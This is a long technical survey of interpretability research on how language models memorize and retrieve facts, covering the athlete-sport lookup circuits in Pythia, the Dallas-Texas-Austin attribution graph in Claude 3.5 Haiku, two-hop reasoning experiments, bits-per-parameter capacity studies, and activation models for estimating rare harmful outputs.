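1. If some macrofeature of the inputs were relevant to the answer, it would help with new examples, which by definition can't happen in a pure memorization task. So such a task has no relevant macrofeatures.
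2. Any intermediate state in the network therefore represents either an irrelevant macrofeature or a mixture of microfeatures that has no simpler description.
3. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps whose results mean something in terms of the task. Here there are no such results to find, so the only explanation of this type is the complete table.

The team did find irrelevant macrofeatures. One can still tell after the last of the five layers that an athlete's first name is George, but that doesn't help explain how the network arrives at baseball. As for mixtures, suppose a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through all the names. This list describes the neuron exactly, but it is itself a lookup table. The network adds up thousands of such tables, and training has adjusted them until the total is highest for the right sport.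 For a neuron in an image classifier, the same kind of list may have a shorter description, such as "a vertical edge on the left".

The team also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to give random yes-or-no answers to pairs of whole numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though all the data was known and no language was involved. The team told a commenter that it left the details out of the posts because the results were uniformly negative.

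The argument's first step is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether a meaningful intermediate result has to be a macrofeature. "This is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and anyone can understand it. Nanda and colleagues could imagine a network with one neuron per person but thought it highly inefficient. Yona and colleagues later found entity cells, which suggest that, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, the lookup can often be split into a step from the name to the person and a step from the person to the facts. The argument still applies to the step from the person to the facts, because nothing about being Michael Jordan implies that he plays basketball, so the model has to memorize that fact.

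It also leaves room for other kinds of explanation. A network could be orderly even if its intermediate states mean nothing, as in the scrambling hypothesis. Or each neuron could be a poor but independent predictor, with the neurons' combined output usually right. Every refuted hypothesis has many close variants, and nobody knows how to search through them efficiently. The team also suggested asking why the network gives an answer instead of how, and tracing the answer to training examples with influence functions, which estimate how much each example contributed to it.

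### Hints in names and links between facts

The Google DeepMind team acknowledged that the sports task is not pure memorization. A classifier given only the last token of a name predicts the sport better than one given only each sport's frequency. Some surnames belong to a single famous athlete, and names from some cultures may be more common in some sports. The team called tasks of this type "memorisation with rules of thumb". The rules can have meaningful intermediate steps, but the exceptions still require a lookup table.

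Such hints don't shorten the table much unless they are strong. If a typical name changes the chances of the three sports from a third each to a half, a quarter and a quarter, storing the sport still takes 1.5 bits instead of 1.58. Over 1,500 athletes, that saves about 130 bits out of 2,400. The team thought the model was much more accurate than it could be from hints alone. Their choice of athletes may make the hints look slightly more useful than they are, since the filter is more likely to keep players whose names happen to suggest the right sport.

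Facts about the same person can also overlap. If a network has stored that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls and that the Bulls are a basketball team, it doesn't need to store his sport separately. The second fact would serve for every other Bulls player too. The nine facts about Jordan included his team and his sport, and the same neurons did not matter for both. This is some evidence that Pythia doesn't derive his sport from his team in these layers, though it comes from a single athlete and from disabling neurons one at a time.

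A commenter on the series suggested that a language model might link arbitrary facts through coincidences, as people often do, and that this could explain why its lookup circuits are so hard to read. For example, someone learning base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, could remember that "VA==" stands for "T" by noticing that VA and T together spell VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax.

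If so, the fourth post's argument would need a qualification. Some intermediate steps would mean something, but they would be unrelated to the task and would differ from one fact to the next. An explanation would have to list the coincidences, and the list might be longer than the original table, because picking out one of 50,000 known facts as a reminder takes 15.6 bits, ten times as many as naming the sport. But the commenter's point was about learning from fewer examples, and a reminder can make a fact easier to learn even if it takes more bits to describe. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

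### Several mechanisms that add up

Naming the right sport also requires the model to recognize that a sport comes next. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied both parts of the task, mostly in the same model. A token's final score is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. They worked out each component's share and divided each attention head's share according to the words it came from. Four mechanisms contribute to an answer such as "Italy" after "The Colosseum is in the country of":

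- **Subject heads** read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** read from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLP layers** at the last position raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

Italy scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Most of the components could not produce the right answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorize the answers, or it could add 1 point if the number is even and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, 8 and 9 score −0.5, and 7 scores −1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero.

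The subject heads often act even when their output is irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This doesn't lead the model to answer "basketball", because the words "country of" don't also raise that score.

None of this explains how the lookup table works internally, because the subject heads read what the early MLP layers have already looked up, and the adding happens afterwards. It does show how much of a correct prediction depends on the table. Naming Jordan's sport is worth 15.6 bits compared with an even guess among 50,000 tokens. Narrowing the choice to three sports accounts for 14.0 of those bits, and picking the right one accounts for the remaining 1.58. The relation heads and the last-position MLP layers could do the narrowing even for an athlete absent from the model's training data. An even guess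 is a very weak baseline, and a model that used only word frequencies would start much closer to the right answer. Even so, an explanation of the low loss on these prompts can attribute a large part of it to general computation.

The *Fact Finding* experiments compared only the three sports with one another, so they left this part out. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit studies for a similar omission. Their evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens.

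### Leaving the table closed

Nanda and colleagues recommended that researchers take the stored facts as given and study how the model represents and uses an athlete's sport, rather than how the early MLP layers compute it. Every language model starts with a table that assigns a vector to each token, and nobody looks for intermediate steps inside it. Nanda and colleagues proposed thinking of the early layers as a similar table for names and phrases of several tokens.

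The comparison works best if the early layers depend only on the last few tokens. The Google DeepMind team tested this in its fifth post by cutting off earlier text and comparing the resulting vectors with the originals. From layer 0 to layer 10, the vectors depended increasingly on distant text. Even at layer 0, the match was imperfect when the nine preceding tokens were kept, and it was particularly poor for punctuation and words such as "and". The approximation is good for an athlete's name, since the model needed no other text to look up the sport, but it is less reliable for a whole document.

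Researchers who treat the lookup table as a black box also can't easily verify that they have found all the facts the layers supply. Nanda and colleagues suggested measuring how much of the model's performance on ordinary text the known facts account for. That would show how much is missing without identifying it.

*Fact Finding* treats this failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model, but not against interpretability in general, because it expects the computations that matter most for safety to come in later layers. A commenter on the paper shared this hope. Language models can often recite canary strings, random sequences placed in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Such a string has no structure to find, but a dangerous ability might still depend on circuits that researchers can recognize without knowing how the model stores each fact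 those circuits use.

About a year later, Nanda described the project's results as "fairly negative" and favoured other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a more readable approximation. Nanda still thought well of the circuit analysis but had seen little work that built on it.

Later studies have mostly not tried to take the lookup table apart. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the attention heads and MLP layers of OLMo-7B through training, treating each MLP layer as a unit, and sorted them by whether they serve general purposes, an entity, a relation's answers or a particular fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to look at neurons again. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations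 of a few learned features, because single neurons seemed too hard to read. Arora and colleagues found that descriptions using MLP neurons can be just as sparse, and used this to trace circuits. Finding a short list of neurons that matter for Michael Jordan would be progress on the question the Google DeepMind team gave up, but it would not by itself explain how the same weights give the right sport for the other 1,499 athletes.

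## The capital of the state containing Dallas: a circuit whose steps are memorized facts

Even if nobody can break a lookup table into simpler parts, an explanation can describe what a model does with the facts it looks up. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. The answer follows from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model could have retrieved one fact and then the other, or memorized the combined answer from a similar sentence.

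### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder as a readable substitute for the MLP layers. It has 30 million features, which are like neurons except that only about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to turn the transcoder into an attribution graph for one prompt:

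1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights and MLP outputs.
2. Run the transcoder version with the same attention weights. At each layer and position, add an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. On this prompt, the result now matches the original model exactly.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two.
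4. Remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

The researchers then manually group features with related meanings. Their "Texas" group, for example, contains features for various Texas-related subjects, but none specific to Dallas or Austin.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

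In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that raise the scores of capital cities in general. Together, the Texas and capital-city features raise the score of "Austin". Another arrow runs from Dallas to features promoting "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, which they had found with a matching prompt, such as one about the state containing Oakland.

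| Place put in for Texas | Strength of the new features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas in every swap. If Haiku had only memorized "Austin" as the answer to this question, activating California features should not have produced "Sacramento". The swaps are therefore good evidence for a separate step from the place to its capital, although swaps to places outside the United States needed four times the strength.

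They reveal less about the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their normal value rather than to zero, which may have cancelled whatever the shortcut contributed. The shortcut also might not exist in Haiku. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a small logical network with a known circuit, such transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. Common penalties for using many features encourage this. Such a bias could add a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, but not a Texas step that the model lacked.

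### The procedure and the facts it uses

To chain two retrievals, a model looks up an attribute of one thing and uses the result as the subject of the next lookup. This algorithm is general, since it works for Oakland as well as Dallas, but the facts it uses are specific to each case. In the graph, these facts are the arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. We can calculate each arrow's strength, but we can't derive its correct destination from anything else. The graph therefore explains the answer on this prompt while taking both facts as given.

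A model that chains facts needs to store fewer of them. Suppose it has to answer questions about 1,000 cities in 50 states, each asking for one of ten attributes of a city's state, such as its capital or governor. Storing every city's state takes 1,000 × log₂ 50, or about 5,600 bits. With chaining, the model stores this table once, along with ten short lists of the states' attributes. If it memorized every combined answer instead, it would need the equivalent of ten city tables, or about 56,000 bits. Chaining can't shorten the city table itself, because a city's state can't be derived from the other stored facts.

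The facts also account for part of the low loss. A model that knew only that the answer was one of 50 equally likely state capitals would have a loss of 5.6 bits on "Austin", while Haiku's loss is 0.03 bits. Chaining makes that reduction possible, but it would produce a wrong capital if either table lacked the right entry.

### Chained facts or memorized answers

Success on real questions is weak evidence of chaining, because the training text may contain the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to encourage the models to learn to chain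 the facts.

On the other 243 pairs, the models could state each fact and could usually combine them if they wrote down the intermediate step, but otherwise did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B beat chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the first name then predicts the city directly, which would make the success closer to memorization than to chaining.

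They got clearer evidence of chaining by combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. No earlier text could contain the combined answer, yet the model was right about 20% of the time. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so with perfect chaining it would have been right about 64% of the time.

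Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 213 two-step questions. The models answered 51% to 54% correctly from their own knowledge. After further training had changed the first fact, such as a person's citizenship, they could state the new fact but answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on it. Shi then replaced the vector for the person's country with the one the model produces when it reads the new country's name. In one model, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. The second lookup therefore still worked, but the first had not supplied the country in a form the second could use. When Shi trained the models to produce that form, they answered 62% to 71% of the original questions correctly.

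In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), memorizing the first fact more thoroughly raised accuracy on the combination from 14% to 36%.

Larger models also chain facts unreliably when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on facts they had memorized. The models combined two of these facts correctly 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models combined up to three correctly at least 94% of the time. The main difficulty therefore seems to be using facts from memory.

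A model that has learned to chain facts may lose that ability as it continues training to predict text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built an artificial corpus on which they could calculate every term of the loss exactly. A standard transformer answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate entity was absent from the two-step training examples. A design that explicitly passes the intermediate entity to a second round of processing learned to answer them. However, when they trained it to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it still recalled both facts.

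When explaining the average loss, we therefore can't assume that the model uses the Dallas circuit whenever a text requires two facts. The model may chain the facts on some texts and may have memorized the combination on others, and it fails on many.

### From one prompt to the average loss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can interpret the error terms. For Haiku, the transcoder's approximation of the MLP outputs has a normalized error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder version without error terms, and its top token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the share would probably be higher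 on ordinary text.

Errors also accumulate along a path. In one sample graph from the smaller model, features accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes, and error terms supplied the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt along paths made up entirely of features.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given. The Dallas graph doesn't explain why attention carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. It found that the relevant attention heads give higher scores to positions with features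 marking a correct answer. The method still does not directly explain why a head attends to one position rather than another, because the attention each position receives depends on the scores of all the others.

According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an experienced person takes about two hours to interpret a graph. If a fact helps to predict one token in a million, that person would have to interpret about a million randomly chosen graphs to find it once, which is roughly 1,000 years of full-time work. Automation could reduce the time, but drawing a graph requires running the model on the prompt, which already gives the loss. Averaging those losses would be random sampling, and the graphs would add nothing to the estimate.

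### Reading connections for all inputs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also looked for connections that don't depend on the prompt. The transcoder's weights determine how strongly any feature s would directly affect a later feature t. Call this connection V. The problem is that millions of features share the same vectors, so V can be large for two features that are never active together. Such a connection has no effect on real text. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied V by a statistic of the activations a:

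V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average over a large sample of text. The result is zero if the two features are never active together. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this correction, but it can give a high rank to connections with tiny weights. It also misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

The correction makes the explanation depend on the input distribution again, because the weights alone don't determine which features occur together. That also depends on what people write about. Ameisen and colleagues didn't need these averages for adding two numbers below 100, which has only 10,000 possible inputs. They kept only features active on at least ten of the sums, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Even for addition, some features work like entries in a small table, such as the entry for adding a number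 ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Transcoders can also split one mechanism into many narrow features, which makes them a weaker basis for general explanations. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example, and the explanation would be a lookup table even where the model had learned a rule.

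### Splitting up the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix, except the vocabulary matrices, as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A second network learned to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, the model needed an average of 205 per token.

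The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together had a loss of 2.72. With only the subcomponents judged necessary at each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. This loss was measured on ordinary text rather than selected prompts, so it shows more directly how much of the model's low loss the subcomponents account for.

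Bushnaq and colleagues explain why a good score of this kind is not enough. One could invent a separate component for each training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, and switch on only that component. The loss would match perfectly, but the components would form a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unnecessary components is switched back on. The invented components would then interfere with one another and ruin the output.

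This requirement should also make it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set does so on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both texts. But the decomposition only partly meets the requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations of unnecessary parts and measured how far the output moved from the original using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations reliably.

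They also used the subcomponents to draw attribution graphs, and they point out that one can't compute the model's output from such a graph without the model. To estimate the loss from structure, as ARC wants to do, one would need the functions the graph leaves out as well as its arrows.

The requirement excludes invented tables, but it should still allow tables that the model actually contains. If a model stores the states of Dallas and Oakland separately, a faithful decomposition should have separate parts for them, and the number of parts would grow with the number of facts. Bushnaq and colleagues' detailed examples are about pronouns, brackets and emoticons, so they don't show whether the method can separate one stored fact from another.

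## Networks built or trained to store random facts

Storage is easier to study when researchers make up the facts. If they pair keys with answers at random, they know exactly how many bits the network has to store. They can then ask how many facts fit in a given number of weights and how often the network recalls them correctly.

### A memory made from one matrix

The matrix memory described earlier recalls facts without error when their keys are perpendicular. With random keys, it can hold many more than d facts in d dimensions, but the facts interfere with each other somewhat.

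Suppose there are N facts, each with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and all of these are random vectors with d entries and length 1. The memory is the sum over all facts

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

Multiplying W by the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + Σ (kᵢ·k₁)vᵢ,

where the sum now covers all the other facts. The first term is the right value. The sum is interference. Two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, so a little of every other value gets mixed in.

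To get an answer, we take the dot product of Wk₁ with each candidate value and pick the candidate with the highest score. The right answer scores about 1. In a wrong candidate's score, each interfering fact contributes a product of two small dot products, about 1/d in size. The signs are random, so N contributions typically add up to √N/d rather than N/d.

Recall fails when the interference lifts some wrong candidate above the right one. The largest of M normally distributed scores is about √(2 ln M) times the typical size, so the right answer usually wins as long as

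(√N/d) × √(2 ln M) < 1, or N < d²/(2 ln M).

Suppose d = 64 and every fact has its own answer, so that M = N. With 100 facts, the typical interference is 10/64, or 0.16, and the strongest wrong candidate scores about 0.47. With 1,000 facts, these figures rise to 0.49 and 1.8, so a wrong candidate usually outscores the right one. The formula omits two other overlaps, one between the keys of the right and wrong facts and one between their values. Each is about 1/√d, or 0.125 here, which matters when N is not much larger than d. If we include them and treat the scores as independent, we predict that the matrix recalls about 98% of the 100 facts and about 9% of the 1,000, compared with 1% and 0.1% for guessing.

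Accuracy declines gradually between these two cases. At the limit, about 350 facts for d = 64, the strongest wrong candidate typically ties with the right one, and the matrix recalls about half the facts.

Recalling every fact is harder, because the right answer must get the highest score even in the worst case. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove that for large d the simple sum recalls every fact if N is below d²/(8 ln N), while the best possible matrix does so up to d²/(2 ln N). In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain that the right answers' scores vary widely under the simple sum, whereas the best matrix raises each one just above the level that the strongest competitors reach. Small matrices can hold more facts than the formula for large d implies. A correction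 conjectured by Barnfield and colleagues would raise the limit for d = 64 from about 350 facts to about 570.

### Explaining the accuracy without the answers

The predicted accuracy of 98% depends only on the number of facts, the number of candidates and the dimension. If we shuffled the answers among the keys and built a new matrix, nearly every recalled answer would change, but the prediction would still be 98%. To predict the answer recalled for a particular key, we would need the table, or the matrix that contains it.

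The prediction assumes that we mark the answers against the same list we used to build the matrix. If we marked the first matrix against the shuffled list, it would be right about 1% of the time. There are 100! ways to pair 100 keys with 100 answers, so assuming that the two lists agree gives us log₂ 100!, or about 525, bits of information.

The earlier statistical summary of 1,000 random answers failed because it left out this agreement. The present explanation also uses statistics, but it adds the premise that the network stored the right pairs. Someone who has only the finished weights can't assume this premise and would need the table to check it.

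### Finding the fact in a sequence

A language model also has to find the key in a text. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", scattered among irrelevant tokens. The transformer has to output the answer that a random table assigns to the pair. The paper proves that it can get every answer right if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights roughly matches the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors.

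The proof uses two designs. In the first, attention stores the facts. The subject raises the scores of all its answers, the relation raises the scores of all its possible answers, and only the right answer gets both increases. Chughtai and colleagues found this kind of addition in Pythia. In the second design, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP layer uses the sum to look up the answer.

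Nichani and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes and found that the number of facts recalled grew in proportion to the total number of weights. Extra attention weights could make up for missing MLP weights, so capacity doesn't explain why researchers have mostly found facts in the MLP layers of language models.

They also followed a simplified transformer through training, with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss started near 5 bits, the value for an even guess among 32 answers, then stayed at 3 bits for a while before falling to zero. During the plateau, the model used only the relation, so when asked for the capital of France it would name any country's capital. Learning which answers belong to which relation explains the first 2 bits of improvement, and the remaining 3 bits require the table of facts.

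Pretrained language models go through similar stages. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models on the same string of up to 1,024 random letters. Pythia 1B took about eight passes to learn which letters occur. Its accuracy then stayed at the level of random guessing for a while before it began to memorize their order.

### MLPs built to hold a given table

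Instead of training a network, one can calculate weights that store a chosen table. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, did this with an MLP in two parts:

1. An encoder turns each key into a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values.
2. A decoder, which is a single matrix, expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right value.

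Short codes are enough because many vectors remain distinguishable after a random projection onto a few dimensions. To build the encoder, Dugan and colleagues choose one of its matrices at random and solve a system of linear equations for another. The table determines which code each key should produce, and therefore the right-hand side of the equations. With enough weights, the equations have a solution for almost any set of keys and any right-hand side, so the same proof that the MLP works applies to every table.

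For F facts with F possible answers, the construction by Dugan and colleagues needs a number of weights proportional to F log F, if the values are well separated. This number cannot grow more slowly in any design, because the facts contain F log₂ F bits and each weight can store only a limited number. The proven bound for the MLP design by Nichani and colleagues is weaker by a factor of log¹¹ F. In experiments, Dugan and colleagues' construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than that design, but about 20 times more than MLPs trained by gradient descent.

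They also defined decodability, a measure of how easily the value vectors can be told apart. It accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the size an MLP needed to store a fixed number of facts, for both built and trained MLPs. The geometry of the value vectors therefore affects both kinds in much the same way. This does not show that trained MLPs use an encoder and a decoder, and the remaining gap in efficiency suggests that they use a better method.

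In another experiment, they inserted a fact-storing MLP into a one-layer transformer and trained the transformer to use it on sentences about books and their authors. They then swapped in an MLP with new facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, and its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. The rest of the network therefore works with either MLP, and one can explain what it does without knowing which facts the MLP stores. However, they had to change the transformer to get this separation, for example by removing the connections that let information bypass the MLP.

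Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analysed a simpler construction that behaves much like the single matrix. They studied the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. With m hidden neurons and a constant C, the smallest margin over all facts is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md)).

The 1 comes from the right answer. The second term is interference and has the same form as before, with d² replaced by md, the number of weights in one of the MLP's matrices. The formula closely matched the margins they measured. They also found that a margin just above zero is not enough inside a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly wrong key and the MLP must still produce the right answer.

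### Why some studies find 2 bits per parameter and others 3.6

No such formula exists for trained language models, so researchers measure their capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. Each person has about 47.6 bits of facts, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type models on biographies of these people and used the loss on the names and facts to calculate how many bits a model must have stored.

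Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when the training text presented each fact 1,000 times. At that capacity, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about roughly 3.8 million people, including their names. Models learned the facts almost perfectly whenever storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Given enough training, one can therefore predict near-perfect recall from the amount of data and the size of the model. This regularity was observed in trained models and does not explain how the weights produce the answers.

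Morris and colleagues got their figure of about 3.6 bits from sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and they counted every bit by which the trained model shortened its description. Several differences push this figure above 2:

- In the biographies, the model also has to learn how sentences are worded, which takes up capacity but does not count as knowledge. In a random sequence, every token counts.
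- The model has to connect a fact with many different phrasings, and Allen-Zhu and Li checked that it could also answer questions about the fact. A random sequence only has to be reproduced word for word.
- Morris and colleagues trained for much longer. Their model with 6.9 million parameters is full after about 36,000 sequences, and at their settings it would see each of these more than 50,000 times. With only 100 presentations per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure fell to 1 bit.

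The precision of the weights affects capacity less than one might expect. When Morris and colleagues doubled precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

Newer measurements, such as Song and Ye's 0.785 bits, still vary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter.

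| Measurement | Material | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and facts only | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Every token | 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits gained over an even guess | 0.785 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter | Savings below 704 bits per sequence | At least 2.00 |

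In the adapter study, measured memorization depends heavily on the counting rule. On the largest dataset, training the adapter for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B shortened the description of new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens. But no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so none counted as memorized and the adapter scored zero.

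Capacity can also be easier to measure than to explain. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a small MLP that learned a random table of zeros and ones at about 2 bits per parameter. The author's best hand-designed solution reached 1.58, so the author could not explain exactly how the network stored that much.

### Shared answers, similar names and rare facts

Real facts differ from random ones in ways that affect these predictions. For example, many real facts have the same answer, whereas the formula d²/(2 ln M) assumes that different facts have different answers. With d = 64 and three candidate answers, the formula would allow more than 1,800 facts. But if 1,000 athletes play three sports in equal numbers, about 333 of them contribute to each sport's score. Their contributions to a wrong sport typically add up to √(333/64), or 2.3, more than twice the score that the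 right fact contributes. The simple matrix would pick the right sport out of the three less than half the time.

Nichani and colleagues point out that a single matrix may hold only about d facts when answers repeat. An MLP can avoid this limit. In their transformer design, the MLP's hidden layer must be about as wide as the largest number of facts that share an answer, up to logarithmic factors. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing how often answers repeat as well as how many facts there are.

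Real names and answers also have vectors that cluster together. Giorlandino and colleagues show that this need not reduce the capacity of the best matrix, which can compensate if the vectors vary more in some directions than in others but still span all of them. The simple sum and the constructed MLPs are more sensitive to clustering. Garcia and colleagues multiply the interference in their formula by three penalties: one for crowded keys, one for crowded values, and one for the tendency of facts with similar keys to have easily confused answers.

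The third penalty could be important for real facts. For example, two brothers may have similar names and play for rival teams in the same league, which makes both the keys and the answers hard to tell apart. Measuring the tendency of similar keys to have similar answers requires knowing which key goes with which answer. An explanation of the accuracy therefore needs a statistic computed from the table, but it still doesn't have to list the entries. With these corrections, the formula also closely matched experiments with artificially clustered vectors. Garcia and colleagues have not yet extended it to the MLPs of pretrained language models.

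Finally, texts mention some facts far more often than others. Nichani and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average loss for this case, which a network can approach by storing the most frequent facts first. Suppose the probability of the fact ranked x is proportional to 1/x², and each answer is one of 1,024 possibilities and so takes 10 bits to store. A network with 1,000 bits of storage has room for the top 100 facts, and its average loss is at least about 0.06 bits. With 10,000 bits, it has room for the top 1,000, and the bound falls to about 0.006 bits. This calculation does not involve specific facts either, but it requires the facts' frequencies, which come from the text, not the weights.

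Training on real text may not use the available capacity as well. When Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 100 times but mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two. Model size and the number of presentations stayed the same, so they alone would not have predicted the difference.

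*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between model size and stored facts to estimate models' parameter counts from the facts they can recall. Predicting how well particular layers recall facts is harder. For the five Pythia layers that look up athletes' sports, one would need to know how many other facts are stored in the same weights.

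## Modelling the distribution of activations

The interference formulas for matrix memories predict accuracy from the typical size of a sum, without computing the sum for any particular fact. An activation model applies the same idea to every layer of a network. It is a probability distribution, or a set of statistics, that describes how the values inside the network vary across inputs. If it describes the last layer well, one can use it to estimate an average over inputs without running the network.

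### From one layer to the next

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) applies activation models to rare disasters. Suppose an AI system proposes actions for engineering projects, and a second network outputs 1 if an action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate how often the second network outputs 1, even if this happens too rarely to show up in billions of tests. The two networks form one larger network, and the method works through it layer by layer:

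1. Choose a family of distributions, such as Gaussians (bell curves, here in many dimensions).
2. Start with the distribution of the inputs.
3. Work out what the next layer does to the current distribution. The result usually falls outside the family, so replace it with the closest member.
4. Repeat this up to the last layer, and read off the probability of a 1.

If KL divergence measures closeness, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances.

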